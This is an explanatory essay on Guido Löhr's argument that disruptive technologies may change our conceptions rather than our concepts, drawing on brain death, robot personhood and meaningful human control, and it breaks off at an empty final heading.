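# Guido Löhr on whether disruptive technologies change our concepts or only our conceptions

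## What is the difference between changing a concept and changing a conception?

Philosophers of technology speak of "conceptual disruption" when a new technology makes people unsure how to apply a familiar idea. Their usual examples include the mechanical ventilator, which left doctors unsure whether some of their patients were dead, and the humanoid robot, which raises the question of whether a machine could count as a person. Writers on the subject often conclude that technology changes our concepts. In *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?* (2023), the philosopher Guido Löhr asked whether people instead keep the concept and change only their conception, meaning their view of what falls under it. The distinction comes from legal and political philosophy.

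### Disruptive technologies

"Disruptive technology" began as a business term, popularised by Clayton Christensen in the 1990s for products that first appeal to a fringe market and later push established firms aside. His main example was small floppy disks. Hopster (2021), in *What are socially disruptive technologies?*, found this too narrow and proposed that a socially disruptive technology unsettles social relations, institutions, values or basic concepts, and not only markets. The floppy disk hardly fits this definition, since it upset an industry without making anyone rethink anything fundamental. The contraceptive pill is a better example. Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* (2023), describe how people began to marry later, and many more women to study law and medicine, once unmarried women could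 get the pill.

Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026) have since offered a new definition in *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*. It is meant to pick out the technologies that need ethical scrutiny because they are disruptive. They stress that disruption makes it harder for people to know how they ought to act, and harder for them to act together. For example, a medical team that cannot agree whether its patient is alive has both problems.

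Van de Poel and colleagues define conceptual disruption as a challenge to the meaning of a concept that may prompt its future revision. People can respond by revising the concept, but also by making it more precise or keeping it as it was. Conceptual disruption can occur without social disruption, as when biologists recognised the archaea, a group of single-celled organisms, as a separate kingdom, which upset a scheme of classification.

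The usual symptom of conceptual disruption is classificatory uncertainty: people do not know whether a word or concept applies to a new case. This can happen because the concept is failing, or because the case is hard even though the concept is fine. The definition does not distinguish between these two causes, and neither does the example used most often in this field.

### The ventilator and brain death

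For most of history, a person whose brain stopped working also stopped breathing, and their heart soon stopped too. A person whose heart stopped lost all brain function within minutes. The ventilators that came into hospitals in the 1950s could push air into the lungs of someone who would never again breathe unaided. Because the heart can beat for a time without signals from the brain, it could now keep beating after the brain had stopped working.

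De Georgia (2014), in *History of brain death as death*, traces how doctors reacted. In 1954 Robert Schwab, a neurologist in Boston, examined a patient on a respirator after a massive brain haemorrhage. He found no reflexes, no spontaneous breathing and no electrical activity in the brain. He and his colleagues concluded that the patient was dead, although the heart was still beating, and turned off the respirator. Five years later in France, Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described the same condition but did not conclude that such patients were dead. They called it *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma, and doubted that doctors had the right to claim to know where life ends.

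In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher took up the matter. Its thirteen members disagreed about their task. Beecher thought at one point that defining irreversible coma would let doctors stop treatment, after which the patient would die, which implies that the patient is still alive. He also thought that death might occur while the heart was still beating. Schwab, more cautious by now, urged him to define only irreversible coma, not death. The transplant surgeon Joseph Murray went through a draft replacing "irreversible coma" with "death".

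The committee's report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), set out the tests: no response even to intense pain, no movement or unaided breathing, no reflexes, and, as confirmation, a flat electroencephalogram (a recording of the brain's electrical activity). Doctors were to repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later, and to declare the patient dead before turning off the respirator. Otherwise, the members reasoned, doctors would be turning it off on someone the law still counted as alive. The committee said it acted because these patients were a burden on families and hospitals, and because outdated criteria were causing controversy over organs for transplantation.

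"Brain death" passed from there into medicine and law. Kansas wrote it into a statute in 1970. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model statute from 1980, a person is dead after irreversibly losing either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. Clinton (2025), in *Defining Death Anew*, reports that the act is now law in thirty-seven states and that its drafters deliberately took no position on how the two criteria are related. An attempt to revise it began in 2020 and stalled in 2023.

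### Concept and conception

The distinction in Löhr's title comes from a separate debate about justice. In *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that the idea of justice has a constant part and a varying part. The constant part is the precept that one should treat like cases alike. This precept gives no guidance until somebody says which likenesses matter, and that is the part that varies between societies and individuals.

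In *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), Rawls (1999) credited Hart and supplied the terms *concept* and *conception*. People hold rival *conceptions* of justice, meaning different sets of principles for assigning rights, duties and benefits. They still share the *concept*, because they can all agree that just institutions draw no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims. They use their own principles to decide what counts as arbitrary or proper. Rawls remarked that the distinction "settles no important questions".

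Ronald Dworkin applied the distinction to constitutional law in a 1972 essay in The New York Review of Books. He imagines telling his children not to treat others unfairly, with some examples in mind. Later, one of the children convinces him that an act he had thought fair was unfair. Dworkin replies that his instruction covered that act from the start, so he has changed his theory of fairness but not the standard he set. If he had instead told them to decide hard cases by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, he would have made a particular conception the standard. The American Constitution forbids "cruel" punishments, though its framers accepted the death penalty. If they appealed to the concept of cruelty, a court may still find the death penalty cruel, and in doing so it enforces the text they wrote.

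Philosophers of language reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that a word like "gold" applies to a certain metal, whatever its users believe about that metal. Archimedes might have accepted a lump as gold because it passed every test he had, even though a modern chemist would reject it. On Putnam's view, Archimedes would then have been wrong about the lump, even given what he meant by his own word for gold.

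Tyler Burge extended this idea beyond metals. In *On the explanatory value of the concept-conception distinction*, Lalumera (2013) discusses Burge's case of a man who learns the word "sofa" normally but later suspects that sofas are works of art or religious objects, and that the talk of sitting on them covers up a delusion. Lalumera gives two reasons against saying that the man has a private concept. He agrees with everyone else about which things are sofas, and the dispute would not end if both sides agreed to use the word differently, since he thinks the rest of us are *wrong about sofas*.

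That second reason gives a rough test. Two parties are probably using different concepts if they can drop their quarrel once each has said what they mean by the word, and the same concept if they can't. The test suggests that doctors share a concept of death with at least the families who go to court to contest a diagnosis of brain death, because a family that believes its daughter is alive will not be satisfied to hear that the hospital means something else by "dead".

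This test is only rough, though, since people may keep fighting over a word because its use has serious consequences, as it does with "dead". Bosworth raises a more general doubt in *What Even is the Concept / Conception Distinction in Political Philosophy?*, arguing that every attempt to identify a single entity that unites rival conceptions backfires. The metal itself can unite rival conceptions of gold. For justice, Rawls relied on a common role and Dworkin on agreed standard cases. Death is awkward because it seems to resemble both gold and justice. Clinton separates biological death, a drawn-out process in the body, from what she calls social-practical death, the legal and cultural status that turns a patient into a corpse with different rights.

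### One history, two descriptions

The best evidence for the claim that the concept of death changed in 1968 is legal. The 1951 edition of Black's Law Dictionary defined death by a total stoppage of the circulation and the end of vital functions such as breathing and pulse, and courts took this literally. In 1958 the Supreme Court of Arkansas rejected the claim that a woman who lay unconscious for 17 days after a car crash had died at the same instant as her husband, who died at the scene. The judges thought it too settled to need evidence that someone who is unconscious but breathing is not dead. If that is what "death" meant, the patients whom the Harvard committee described were alive, and calling them dead meant using an old word for a new concept. The committee itself foresaw a "change in the current legal concept of death". The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Death Committee Called Callous*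 likewise described the committee's job as formulating a new definition to replace the one in Black's. Later critics have asked defenders of brain death to explain the new concept. According to *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies*, whoever introduces a new definition of death must also supply a coherent concept behind it, one that explains why the loss of a single organ should amount to the death of the whole organism.

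But the committee also announced "a new criterion for death" in the first line of its report, and one can change a criterion without changing the thing it is a criterion of. Beecher himself made this distinction in 1970, treating the definition of death as a matter for philosophers and theologians and the criteria as a technical problem. Two years later the legal scholars Alexander Capron and Leon Kass distinguished four levels, from the basic concept through general physiological standards and operational criteria to specific tests. They argued that a legislature could act on the standards without changing the concept.

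On this view, a stopped heart was only ever a sign of death, and it was reliable because the brain died soon afterwards. In the early 1980s, the neurologist James Bernat and two co-authors argued that all death is brain death, so a doctor who feels for a pulse is collecting evidence about the brain. Doctors had changed which signs they relied on before. *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination* recounts how they once looked for rigor mortis and putrefaction, and how in the nineteenth century Eugène Bouchut recommended using the stethoscope to confirm that circulation had stopped. It would be odd to say that the stethoscope changed anyone's concept of death.

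Both descriptions fit because, before the ventilator, circulation and brain function practically always failed together. People who meant "the circulation has stopped for good" by "dead" and people who meant "the brain has stopped for good" would have called the same individuals dead. Their past use of the word therefore doesn't show which they meant. Most of them probably meant neither in particular, because they had no reason to choose. The Arkansas ruling comes closest to an exception, and it favours the view that the concept changed. But someone who thinks that only the test changed can answer that the judges were applying the accepted test of their day, much as Archimedes would have done with his lump of metal.

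The new term does not settle whether the concept of death has changed, either. Van de Poel and colleagues call brain death "a new concept". They may be right, but a community can add a concept of brain death while its concept of death stays the same, just as it can acquire a concept of heart failure. People disagree about whether brain death is death. The philosopher Richard Roelofs, whom Clinton discusses, suggested in 1978 that doctors could leave that question to philosophers and ask only whether to *treat* brain-dead patients as dead. On his proposal, the practice could change even if the concept of death did not.

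### Three views of what a concept is

More historical evidence will not settle whether a concept or only a conception has changed, partly because "same concept" means different things on different theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* starts from a pretheoretical sense in which concepts are the constituents of thoughts. Beyond that philosophers disagree, even about whether a concept is the same thing as the meaning of a word. Sarah Sawyer, developing Burge's ideas, distinguishes the two. On her view, a statute could give "death" a new meaning while people went on thinking about the same thing.

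One family of theories ties a concept to its reference or extension, meaning the thing or class of things it picks out. Putnam's gold example fits this view. If "death" always referred to a biological event, such as the point at which an organism stops working as a whole, then its extension was fixed before anyone built a ventilator. Schwab and the Arkansas judges could not both be right about a heart-beating patient with no brain function, and medicine improved its test for death while the concept stayed the same. New cases alone don't change a concept on this view, just as the birth of a puppy doesn't change the concept of a dog. But this conclusion about death depends on a claim about what the word referred to. Someone who thinks it referred to the end of circulation can accept the same theory and conclude that the committee replaced one concept with another.

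Many psychologists have instead thought of a concept as the information a person has stored in memory about a kind of thing and uses to recognise it. A beating heart surely belonged to what doctors in 1950 had stored about the living. On this view the ventilator did change concepts, though person by person and at different speeds. De Georgia mentions a survey from the following years in which 15 per cent of more than 400 neurologists still insisted on the heart and lungs as the test for death. But this view nearly erases the line between concept and conception, since almost any important change of belief counts as a change of concept. It also makes it hard to say what the 15 per cent and their colleagues were disagreeing about. The philosopher Georges Rey, whom Lalumera quotes, has objected to this approach for decades because he thinks concepts are what "remain stable across variability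 in conceptions".

Finally, inferentialists hold that the content of a concept lies in the inferences and commitments that its use licenses. Some inferences lead to the judgement that someone is dead, for instance from the absence of a pulse, while others follow from it, for instance that doctors may stop treatment, the family may hold a funeral and the heirs inherit. The Harvard committee changed the first kind, so that a beating heart no longer showed that the patient was alive. It left the second kind largely in place and relied on it, because the point of declaring death before touching the respirator was to secure those consequences. Whether the concept survived depends on which inferences are essential to it, and it is not obvious that any are. Timothy Williamson has described a competent English speaker and good logician who refuses to accept even that every vixen is a vixen, because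 he believes that there are no vixens and that "every" implies existence. He still seems to have the concept of a vixen. If he does, the loss of the inference from heartbeat to life is not enough for an inferentialist to conclude that the concept of death was lost too.

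## What does Löhr argue in the 2023 paper?

In his abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Löhr begins with the common claim that new technologies challenge some of our most fundamental distinctions, such as those between person and object, natural and artificial, and dead and alive. He asks whether this disruption changes the concepts themselves or only "our operationalizations and applications of the same concepts". He argues that philosophers of disruptive technology should stop focusing on individual conceptual change. The reconstruction below rests on that abstract and Löhr's other work from the same years, not on the paper's full text, so the steps between his question and his answer are partly inferred.

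### From disruption to change

When a new technology leaves people unsure how to apply a concept, they can resolve the uncertainty without changing the concept. They can adopt a new operationalisation, which is a procedure for finding out whether a concept applies, such as a test score that psychologists use to measure intelligence. They can also make a new application, which is a verdict in a particular case. If a court ruled that anything able to get through a week of interviews counts as having a mind, it would be adopting a new operationalisation. If it then ruled that a certain robot had a mind, it would be applying the concept to a new thing. Neither ruling has to change what the word "mind" means. So new tests and surprising verdicts are not enough to show that a technology has changed a concept.

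Löhr has not always drawn the line between operationalisation and conceptual change in the same place. In *Inferentialist conceptual engineering* (2022), he and Sigurd Jorem describe conceptual engineering as trying to change our conceptual repertoire, and one of their examples is a researcher who operationalises a concept for an experiment. In the 2023 abstract, operationalisation is the alternative to conceptual change. The two accounts are compatible if a repertoire can include procedures as well as concepts, but the boundary is not sharp even in his own work.

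His proposal concerns *individual* conceptual change, meaning change in a single concept. The natural alternative is to study the whole conceptual scheme. In a chapter of *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, Löhr and his co-authors note that a technology may challenge single concepts or the scheme as a whole. Most plausibly, then, he wants philosophers to study how a technology upsets the connections among many concepts and how people restore them. This is an inference, though his "framework" paper and his work with Hopster also suggest it.

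### When people call a robot a person

Van de Poel and colleagues, with Löhr among the contributors, ask whether a humanoid robot that looks and acts like a human is a person or an inert machine. Suppose that a company sells robots that cook, hold a conversation and remember everyone's birthday, and that after some years many owners call theirs a person. (The details of this example, and the verdicts on it, are not Löhr's.)

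Perhaps the owners have always thought that a person must be able to feel things and act for reasons, and living with the robots has convinced them that the robots do both. In that case their opinion about robots has changed, but their concept of a person has not. If they learned that someone in a call centre had been supplying the robots' side of the conversation, they would stop calling the robots persons. Their sceptical neighbours think they are wrong about robots, and both sides have some idea of what would count as evidence.

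But perhaps the owners agree that the robots feel nothing. They call them persons because the robots have a place in the household, and no discovery about the machinery would make them stop. A neighbour might accept that the owners use "person" in this sense, and then the only remaining disagreement would be about which meaning the law should use. This would be good evidence that the owners have a new concept. Lawyers already do something similar when they call a company a legal person without thinking it has feelings.

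Real owners would probably be harder to classify. Few of them would have decided beforehand whether a person has to feel, because until then everything that could hold a conversation could also feel. Circulation and brain function were linked in the same way before the ventilator. An owner could also insist she has learned that feeling was never necessary for being a person. She would then be claiming that she has the same concept as before but a better theory of it, like the father in Dworkin's story after his child corrects him about fairness.

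Philosophers disagree about how to interpret such claims. A survey article that Löhr co-wrote opens with the example of a philosopher who argues that state-sponsored cyberattacks on central targets are always acts of war. Conceptual analysts think he is describing our concept of war, realists think he is describing war itself, and others think he is proposing that we adopt a different concept. Someone who says that her robot is a person could be doing any of these things, and she may not know which.

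### Inferences and commitments

Löhr's own view of concepts makes this uncertainty less troubling. He and Jorem developed it in reply to Max Deutsch, who had argued that conceptual engineers have nothing to repair because "knowledge" already refers to knowledge and "woman" to women. Jorem and Löhr think Deutsch would be right if a word were only a label for a set of things. The set of all marriages is no better, as a set, than the set of marriages between a man and a woman. Appealing to the word's intension, a function that gives the set of things it applies to in each possible world, doesn't help either. The only fault they can find in such a function is that it might leave some cases undecided, and many useful words, such as "sandwich", do that. But people campaigned for same-sex marriage because of the rights and duties that follow from being married.

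Jorem and Löhr recommend looking at a concept's inferential role, which consists of the conditions for applying it and the consequences of doing so. If you say that there is a shark in the bay, your reason may be that you saw a fin, and it follows that I shouldn't go for a swim. If you say that there is a duck in the bay, your reason can't be that you saw a fin, and I can still swim. The conditions for applying a concept ought to make the consequences appropriate. Their example is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Behring Breivik, who was nearly exempted from punishment because of a proposed diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia. If a diagnosis has that effect, the criteria for making it matter a great deal.

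Jorem and Löhr also discuss a case from the British version of the Swedish television series *Real Humans*, in which a father called Joe has sex with Anita, the family's humanoid robot. He regards this as masturbation with a sex toy. His wife Laura regards it as adultery, and he has to move out for a while. Anita is conscious, but nobody in the family knows this yet. Jorem and Löhr stress how much the classification matters, because if Joe has cheated, he deserves blame and Laura has a reason to leave him. They allow that what Joe did might count as cheating under our present concept without justifying Laura's leaving. In that case, they think, we would have to repair the concept or make a new one.

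The story can be used to separate concepts from conceptions, though they don't use it that way. Joe defends himself by saying that Anita is just a machine. If he found out that she was conscious and admitted that he had cheated, he would have changed his mind about Anita while keeping his concept of cheating. If he instead came to accept that a man can cheat on his wife with a machine that feels nothing, it would be more tempting to say that his concept had changed.

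In *Commitment engineering* (2021), Löhr had already described conceptual engineers as working mainly on what speakers commit themselves to and what they entitle one another to do. An owner who calls her robot a person takes on commitments. If she later advertises it for sale, her friends can ask how she can sell a person. If nobody sees anything odd in the sale, "person" was probably just a term of affection. We can observe these reactions without a theory of what concepts are.

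However, they do not show whether the owner has a new concept. Owners who believe that their robots feel and owners who no longer care whether robots feel may be equally unwilling to sell. The two groups differ in the reasons they would accept for calling something a person, and an inferentialist still has to decide which of those reasons belong to the concept and which are just beliefs about persons. Jorem and Löhr call this a "long-standing theoretical problem" and leave it unsolved. They assume only that conceptual engineers should try to change inferential roles, not that concepts are inferential roles. Löhr is similarly cautious in the 2021 paper, where he says that his account does not rely on representations but does not rule them out.

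So his theory does not answer the question in the title of the 2023 paper, but it gives a reason to look beyond single concepts. Jorem and Löhr point out that the consequences of applying one concept are among the conditions for applying others. If a robot is a person, then wiping its memory might be killing, owning it might be slavery, and Joe might be an adulterer. A philosopher who asked only whether the content of "person" had changed would miss most of these consequences.

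Robots could also unsettle these connections without anyone calling them persons. In a 2022 paper on robot rights, summarised on PhilPeople, Löhr considers the rights people have against each other when they act together. If two people are carrying a sofa upstairs, for instance, neither may just let go. He argues that we have reason to ascribe such rights even to robots that feel nothing, provided that we collaborate with them. People who accepted this would treat robots as partners with rights while still denying that robots are persons. The concept of a person might be unchanged, but having rights against a partner would no longer be a sign of having feelings.

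### The reply to Machery

Löhr also discusses concepts in psychology in a 2023 reply to the philosopher Edouard Machery (abstract on PhilPeople). Machery has argued that psychologists should drop the word "concept" because they use it for things that have too little in common. These include summaries of what is typical of a category (prototypes), memories of particular members (exemplars) and beliefs about causes (theories). Löhr traces this conclusion to the assumption that a concept is a stable body of information, the same in every context. He sees no reason to define concepts that way.

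He suggests that the way the pieces are connected in memory unites them. People treat a tomato as a vegetable when shopping and as a fruit when thinking about botany. If they reflect, they notice the conflict and resolve it, which suggests that both beliefs already belonged to a single concept. By contrast, people feel no need to reconcile their beliefs about gold with their beliefs about water.

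Applied to the robot, which Löhr doesn't discuss there, this means that an owner may see it as someone when it tells a joke and as something when she plugs it in to charge. She doesn't need two concepts of a person to do this. If she thinks about it, she will notice that her reactions conflict and try to settle on one. If she becomes convinced that the robot is a person, she will have reorganised the information in a concept she already had.

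That verdict is about concepts in the psychologist's sense, which are close to what Rawls and Dworkin called conceptions, so it is not a verdict in favour of "only a conception", though it may sound like one. In his reply, Löhr sets aside the other sense, in which concepts are the constituents of thoughts. He had argued in an earlier paper that the two notions are compatible and complement each other. If so, we can use the psychological notion to explain how the owner recognises persons and why she wavers, but not to determine whether she and her neighbour are thinking about the same thing when they disagree.

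### Does the argument need the theory?

The distinction between disrupting a concept and changing it doesn't depend on inferentialism or any other theory of concepts. Every theory has to allow that people can be unsure whether a robot is a person and then decide that it is not, for the same reasons they would always have given.

One can also accept a modest form of the advice to stop focusing on individual concepts without accepting inferentialism. Someone who thinks that "person" refers to a fixed kind of being will say that the owners' concept stayed the same, and that the owners are either right or wrong about robots. Someone who equates a concept with stored information will say that it changed as soon as the owners learned anything important. Both get their answer from their theory of concepts and learn very little about robots. A philosopher of technology who doesn't want her conclusions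 to depend on that dispute has good reason to describe what people now infer, permit and blame one another for, and to leave open whether a concept has changed. She needs only to accept that the dispute is unsettled. Löhr may well intend something stronger, for instance that once we have described those changes, nothing important about the concept is left to find out. That claim does need something like his theory, and the theory makes it only partly plausible.

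One reason for doubt is that inferentialism can count too many changes as conceptual change. Jorem and Löhr prefer to include the consequences of applying a concept in its content, because this lets them treat changes to those consequences in the same way as changes to the conditions for applying it. But then a parliament that gives everyone a new right to privacy would seem to have changed the concept of a person, and hardly anyone would describe it that way. To avoid this result, they would have to decide which consequences are essential, a problem they set aside.

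The other reason is moral. Suppose that people in 2080 agree that robots are persons, and that their grandparents scrapped robots by the thousand. If they have *discovered* that robots are persons, their grandparents did something terrible without knowing it, but if they have only begun to use "person" for anything with a place in a household, their grandparents may have done nothing wrong. Their inferences about how to treat robots could be identical in both cases, so describing those inferences would not capture the difference. An inferentialist can reply that people in 2080 will also draw inferences about the past, including "they wronged the robots". This is true, but whether they are right to draw that inference depends on whether they have discovered something or changed what they mean by "person".

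Löhr gives a partial answer in another paper from 2022, on the ethics of changing words. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, he argues that good reasons for changing a concept aren't enough to justify lobbying for the change if it would be socially and conceptually disruptive. If the robot company ran advertisements urging people to call its products persons, the disruption would, on his view, count against the campaign however good the reasons for the change. This helps us judge the company, because we can assess disruption without a theory of concepts, but it doesn't help the people of 2080 judge their grandparents.

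## What follows for the claim that technology changes concepts?

Cases of disruption are weak evidence that technology changes our concepts, although people who make this claim usually cite them. On Löhr's definition, a disruption can leave every concept unchanged. In *Linguistic Interventions and the Ethics of Conceptual Disruption* (2022), he defines conceptual disruption as a challenge to how people intuitively classify things that leaves them uncertain about the *application conditions* of a word or concept. These are the conditions something must meet for the word or concept to apply to it. The challenge need not be deliberate.

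A shopper who knows exactly which of a tomato's genes a breeder altered, but still doesn't know whether to call the tomato natural, has the kind of uncertainty Löhr means. If she didn't know whether the breeder had altered any genes, she would only lack information about the tomato. The definition doesn't cover how she settles what to call the tomato, or whether her concept changes when she does.

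In the same paper, Löhr also objects to campaigns for disruptive conceptual changes, and his objection depends on distinguishing disruption from change. Suppose a campaign to widen the word "parent" fails and everyone returns to the old usage. The campaign may still have done harm by making schools and courts unsure whose signature they needed, even though the concept did not change.

### Gaps, overlaps and misalignments

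Löhr and his co-authors distinguish three types of disruption. One is a *conceptual gap*, in which people lack an adequate concept for something new. In *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, Hopster, Brey and colleagues (2023) discuss the artificial womb, a device that would carry a foetus to term outside anyone's body. They suggest that taking the baby out after forty weeks would not quite be "giving birth", because that involves two living beings and here there is only one, and that a separate concept might help.

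It isn't obvious that we lack a concept for this, though. We could say that a child from an artificial womb was born although nobody gave birth to it. A similar puzzle arises in *Macbeth*, where no man "of woman born" can harm the king, and Macduff escapes the description because he was delivered by caesarean. Hardly anyone would now deny that such a child is born of a woman, but it would be a stretch to say that we have a different concept of birth from Shakespeare's audience. If hospitals did adopt a new word for emptying an artificial womb, people would have added a concept because of a technology. This would be a modest conceptual change, since "birth" could go on meaning what it always had.

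In a *conceptual overlap*, more than one existing concept seems to fit, and the concepts conflict. Van de Poel and colleagues give the example of the genetically modified tomato, which seems both natural and artificial. The label matters because people tend to think of natural things as healthy but also wild, and of artificial things as safer, more regulated and somebody's responsibility. They suggest that the distinction between nature and artefact may no longer be useful.

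If people abandoned the distinction because of such tomatoes, they would have lost a concept. But farmers were selecting tomatoes for size and taste long before genetic engineering, so ordinary tomatoes were already partly a human product. A shopper who learns this may conclude that fewer things are natural than she had thought. That would change her conception of the natural, but probably not the concept. A food authority can avoid the question by requiring the label "genetically modified".

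In a *conceptual misalignment*, people can apply an existing concept without difficulty, but the result conflicts with their values when they think about it. Van de Poel and colleagues imagine a military drone that selects its own targets and mistakes a civilian target for a military one. The commander did not control the decision, and we usually think that people are not responsible for what they don't control. The drone can't be responsible either, because it has no awareness of what it is doing. Philosophers call a harm for which nobody can be blamed a *responsibility gap*, which is different from the "conceptual gap" described above. One response is to give up the conviction that responsibility gaps are always bad, which changes a moral belief but not the concepts of control and responsibility.

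So none of the three types requires anyone to alter an existing concept. Hopster and colleagues accept something close to this. Social media let citizens and non-citizens join the same political debates, which makes it hard to say where a country's "democratic public sphere" begins and ends. They think this has made several conceptions of the public sphere possible, while the concept itself may be adequate and worth preserving. They add that a challenge to a conception may also count as conceptual disruption, though it is not the same as the disruption of a concept. A list of conceptual disruptions may therefore include cases in which no concept was disrupted or changed.

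### Keeping concepts in working order

In another 2023 paper, Hopster and Löhr consider what people aim to do when they respond to such disruptions. Conceptual engineers usually describe their work as *amelioration*, or improving defective concepts. Sally Haslanger, for example, wanted to associate "woman" and "man" with new concepts to help the fight for gender equality. Hopster and Löhr argue that people who face a disruptive technology are more often engaged in *conceptual adaptation*. They are trying to keep their concepts functioning in new circumstances rather than improve them.

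Their first case study is the ventilator. The concept of brain death improved on the confusion that the ventilator had caused, but not obviously on the time before the ventilator, when nobody needed the concept. This is a good point about the aims of the people involved, but it leaves open whether the concept of death changed as well.

The second case is about robots that people may one day treat as lovers. On a behaviourist view, a robot that speaks and acts like a human lover really loves. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Lily Frank argue that what goes on inside the robot matters too, and that present robots do not qualify. Hopster and Löhr expect manufacturers to favour the behaviourist view because it would help them sell robots. Hopster and Löhr call the two views *conceptions* of love, yet treat a choice between them as an adaptation of our concepts.

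"Conceptions" seems the right word here. If a man wonders whether his robot loves him, hearing that it does "in the behaviourist sense" will not reassure him, because he wants to know whether it loves him. The two sides give different answers to that same question.

The last case comes from a dispute over large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In spring 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models and warning of "digital minds" that their creators could not control. A group of AI ethicists replied that this language wrongly attributes agency to machines, when accountability lies with the people who build them. Hopster and Löhr present the reply as a complaint about misalignment, since calling a model an agent may help its developers avoid blame.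 But the ethicists thought the letter had misapplied the existing concept of agency, and they wanted people to go on using that concept as before, not to adopt a new one. Hopster and Löhr allow for this, since they count the *preservation* of a concept under pressure as one form of adaptation.

A concept's function can be preserved even if the concept itself is replaced. Hopster and Löhr compare adaptation to sharpening a knife that no longer cuts. A sharpened knife is still the same knife, but a cook can also go on cutting by buying a new one. Marchiori and Sta. Maria (2026), in *Conceptualising conceptual resilience*, give a legal example. Lawyers supplemented the concept of liability with that of *strict* liability, under which a dog's owner, for instance, may have to pay for the damage it does even if nobody can show that the owner was careless. The law could still allocate responsibility,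 but it now used two concepts to do so instead of one. Marchiori and Sta. Maria think that some concepts keep their function by staying fixed and others by adapting.

A shared function doesn't prove that the concept is the same, because whether the function is shared depends on how one describes it. If the function of "dead" is to tell doctors when they may stop treating someone as a patient, then a criterion based on the heart and one based on the brain can both perform it. But only the heart criterion can perform it if the function is to pick out people whose circulation has stopped for good. Hopster and Löhr favour an undemanding notion of function, roughly whatever matters to us about a concept in a given context. This suits their purpose because they care mainly about whether the whole repertoire of concepts still works, but it can't settle whether any one concept is still the same.

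### Meaningful human control

The drone example shows why the distinction matters. One can accept responsibility gaps or try to close them by rethinking what control is. In *Technology as Driver for Morally Motivated Conceptual Engineering*, Veluwenkamp, Capasso and colleagues (2022) begin with what they call the engineering conception, on which you control a system as long as you can physically intervene in its operation. A driver using adaptive cruise control therefore has control and may be to blame for a crash, even if she does not know how to intervene correctly. On this conception, nobody controls a fully autonomous car, which is why some people conclude that such cars should be illegal.

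Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an alternative in 2018, taking the phrase "meaningful human control" from the political debate about autonomous weapons. Their account has two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the whole system, including its human parts, responds to the relevant human reasons for acting.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and appreciates their own responsibility for what it does.

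Being able to intervene is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. A commander who has an abort button but only half a second to judge the target would lack meaningful control. A drone that nobody could recall might still be under meaningful control if it reliably held its fire whenever its commander had reason to want it to, and if someone understood the drone and their own responsibility for it.

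Van de Poel and colleagues describe meaningful human control as a possible revision of the *concept* of control, citing Veluwenkamp and colleagues, who instead call it a new *conception*. Calling it a conception needs defending, because critics have complained that the proposal changes the topic. Veluwenkamp and colleagues reply that two conceptions belong to the same concept if they are similar enough, and that the context determines which similarities count. When we ask about control in order to find out who is responsible, any conception suitably connected to responsibility is on topic, and they think meaningful human control serves this purpose best for autonomous systems. They claim only that playing the same role is sometimes a reason to think the topic is the same.

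Ordinary usage gives them some support. As they point out, we call an explosion controlled when a demolition team brings a building down as planned, though nobody can intervene once the charges go off. So the ability to intervene may never have been essential to control, and engineers may have mistaken one conception of control for the whole concept.

However, they also say that the driver may truly have causal control of her car and truly lack meaningful human control, which supports the opposite conclusion. An engineer could accept both statements without giving up any of her own views. The rough test drawn from the sofa example therefore suggests that there are two concepts of control. The engineer and the ethicist would still disagree about whether the driver is to blame. It may therefore be best to say that meaningful human control is a distinct concept, and that its supporters have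 used it to build a new conception of responsibility. Both sides mean the same thing by "responsible" but disagree about what kind of control responsibility requires.

The distinction between changing a concept and changing a conception matters most when a court has to apply an old rule. Suppose a military code written in 1990 demands "human control" over every attack, and prosecutors charge a commander who had an abort button but no time to use it sensibly. If meaningful human control is the best conception of what the code already required, the court can convict him under the code as it stands, much as Dworkin's judges could find the death penalty cruel. If it is a different concept, the court would be punishing him under a rule that did not exist when he acted. Drafters of a new code can avoid the problem by writing the tracking and tracing conditions into it. Whether to ban driverless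 cars depends on whether those two conditions are enough for someone to be responsible and whether a given car meets them, not on whether meaningful human control counts as a new concept.

Sometimes a technology only gives people a reason to prefer one existing conception to another. Veluwenkamp and colleagues argue that freedom as non-interference doesn't capture what is worrying about large technology companies, which can have power over people without exercising it. They recommend freedom as non-domination, which requires that nobody be able to interfere with you unaccountably. Political philosophers such as Philip Pettit had already developed this conception with the state in mind.

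### From concepts to moral norms

Löhr has not always kept to the cautious wording of his 2023 abstract. *Socially Disruptive Technologies and Conceptual Engineering* (Veluwenkamp, Hopster and colleagues, 2024), a special-issue introduction he co-wrote, refers to technology changing "the world and our concepts". The abstract of Hillenbrink and Löhr's *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?* (2026) is closer to his earlier position. In it, they write that new technologies can "reshape" moral beliefs, practices, norms and values, whereas they "challenge" concepts such as death, responsibility and health. These verbs fit the distinction between changing a concept and disrupting it, but an abstract is weak evidence of a settled view, and the paper's keywords include "conceptual change".

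Moral norms can change while concepts stay the same. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* sets out a taxonomy by John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra, who hold that technology can affect morality by, among other things, giving people new options, making old ones easier or harder, or changing what they expect of each other. For example, now that nearly everyone carries a phone, a guest who turns up an hour late without sending a message seems ruder than he would have in 1980. We expect more of him, but our concept of rudeness is the same. In Hillenbrink and Löhr's own examples, it is harder to separate changes in norms from changes in concepts. A surgeon who believes she may take a heart only from the dead can start removing hearts from brain-dead donors without giving up that norm, provided she accepts that they are dead.

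## How have others working on conceptual disruption replied?

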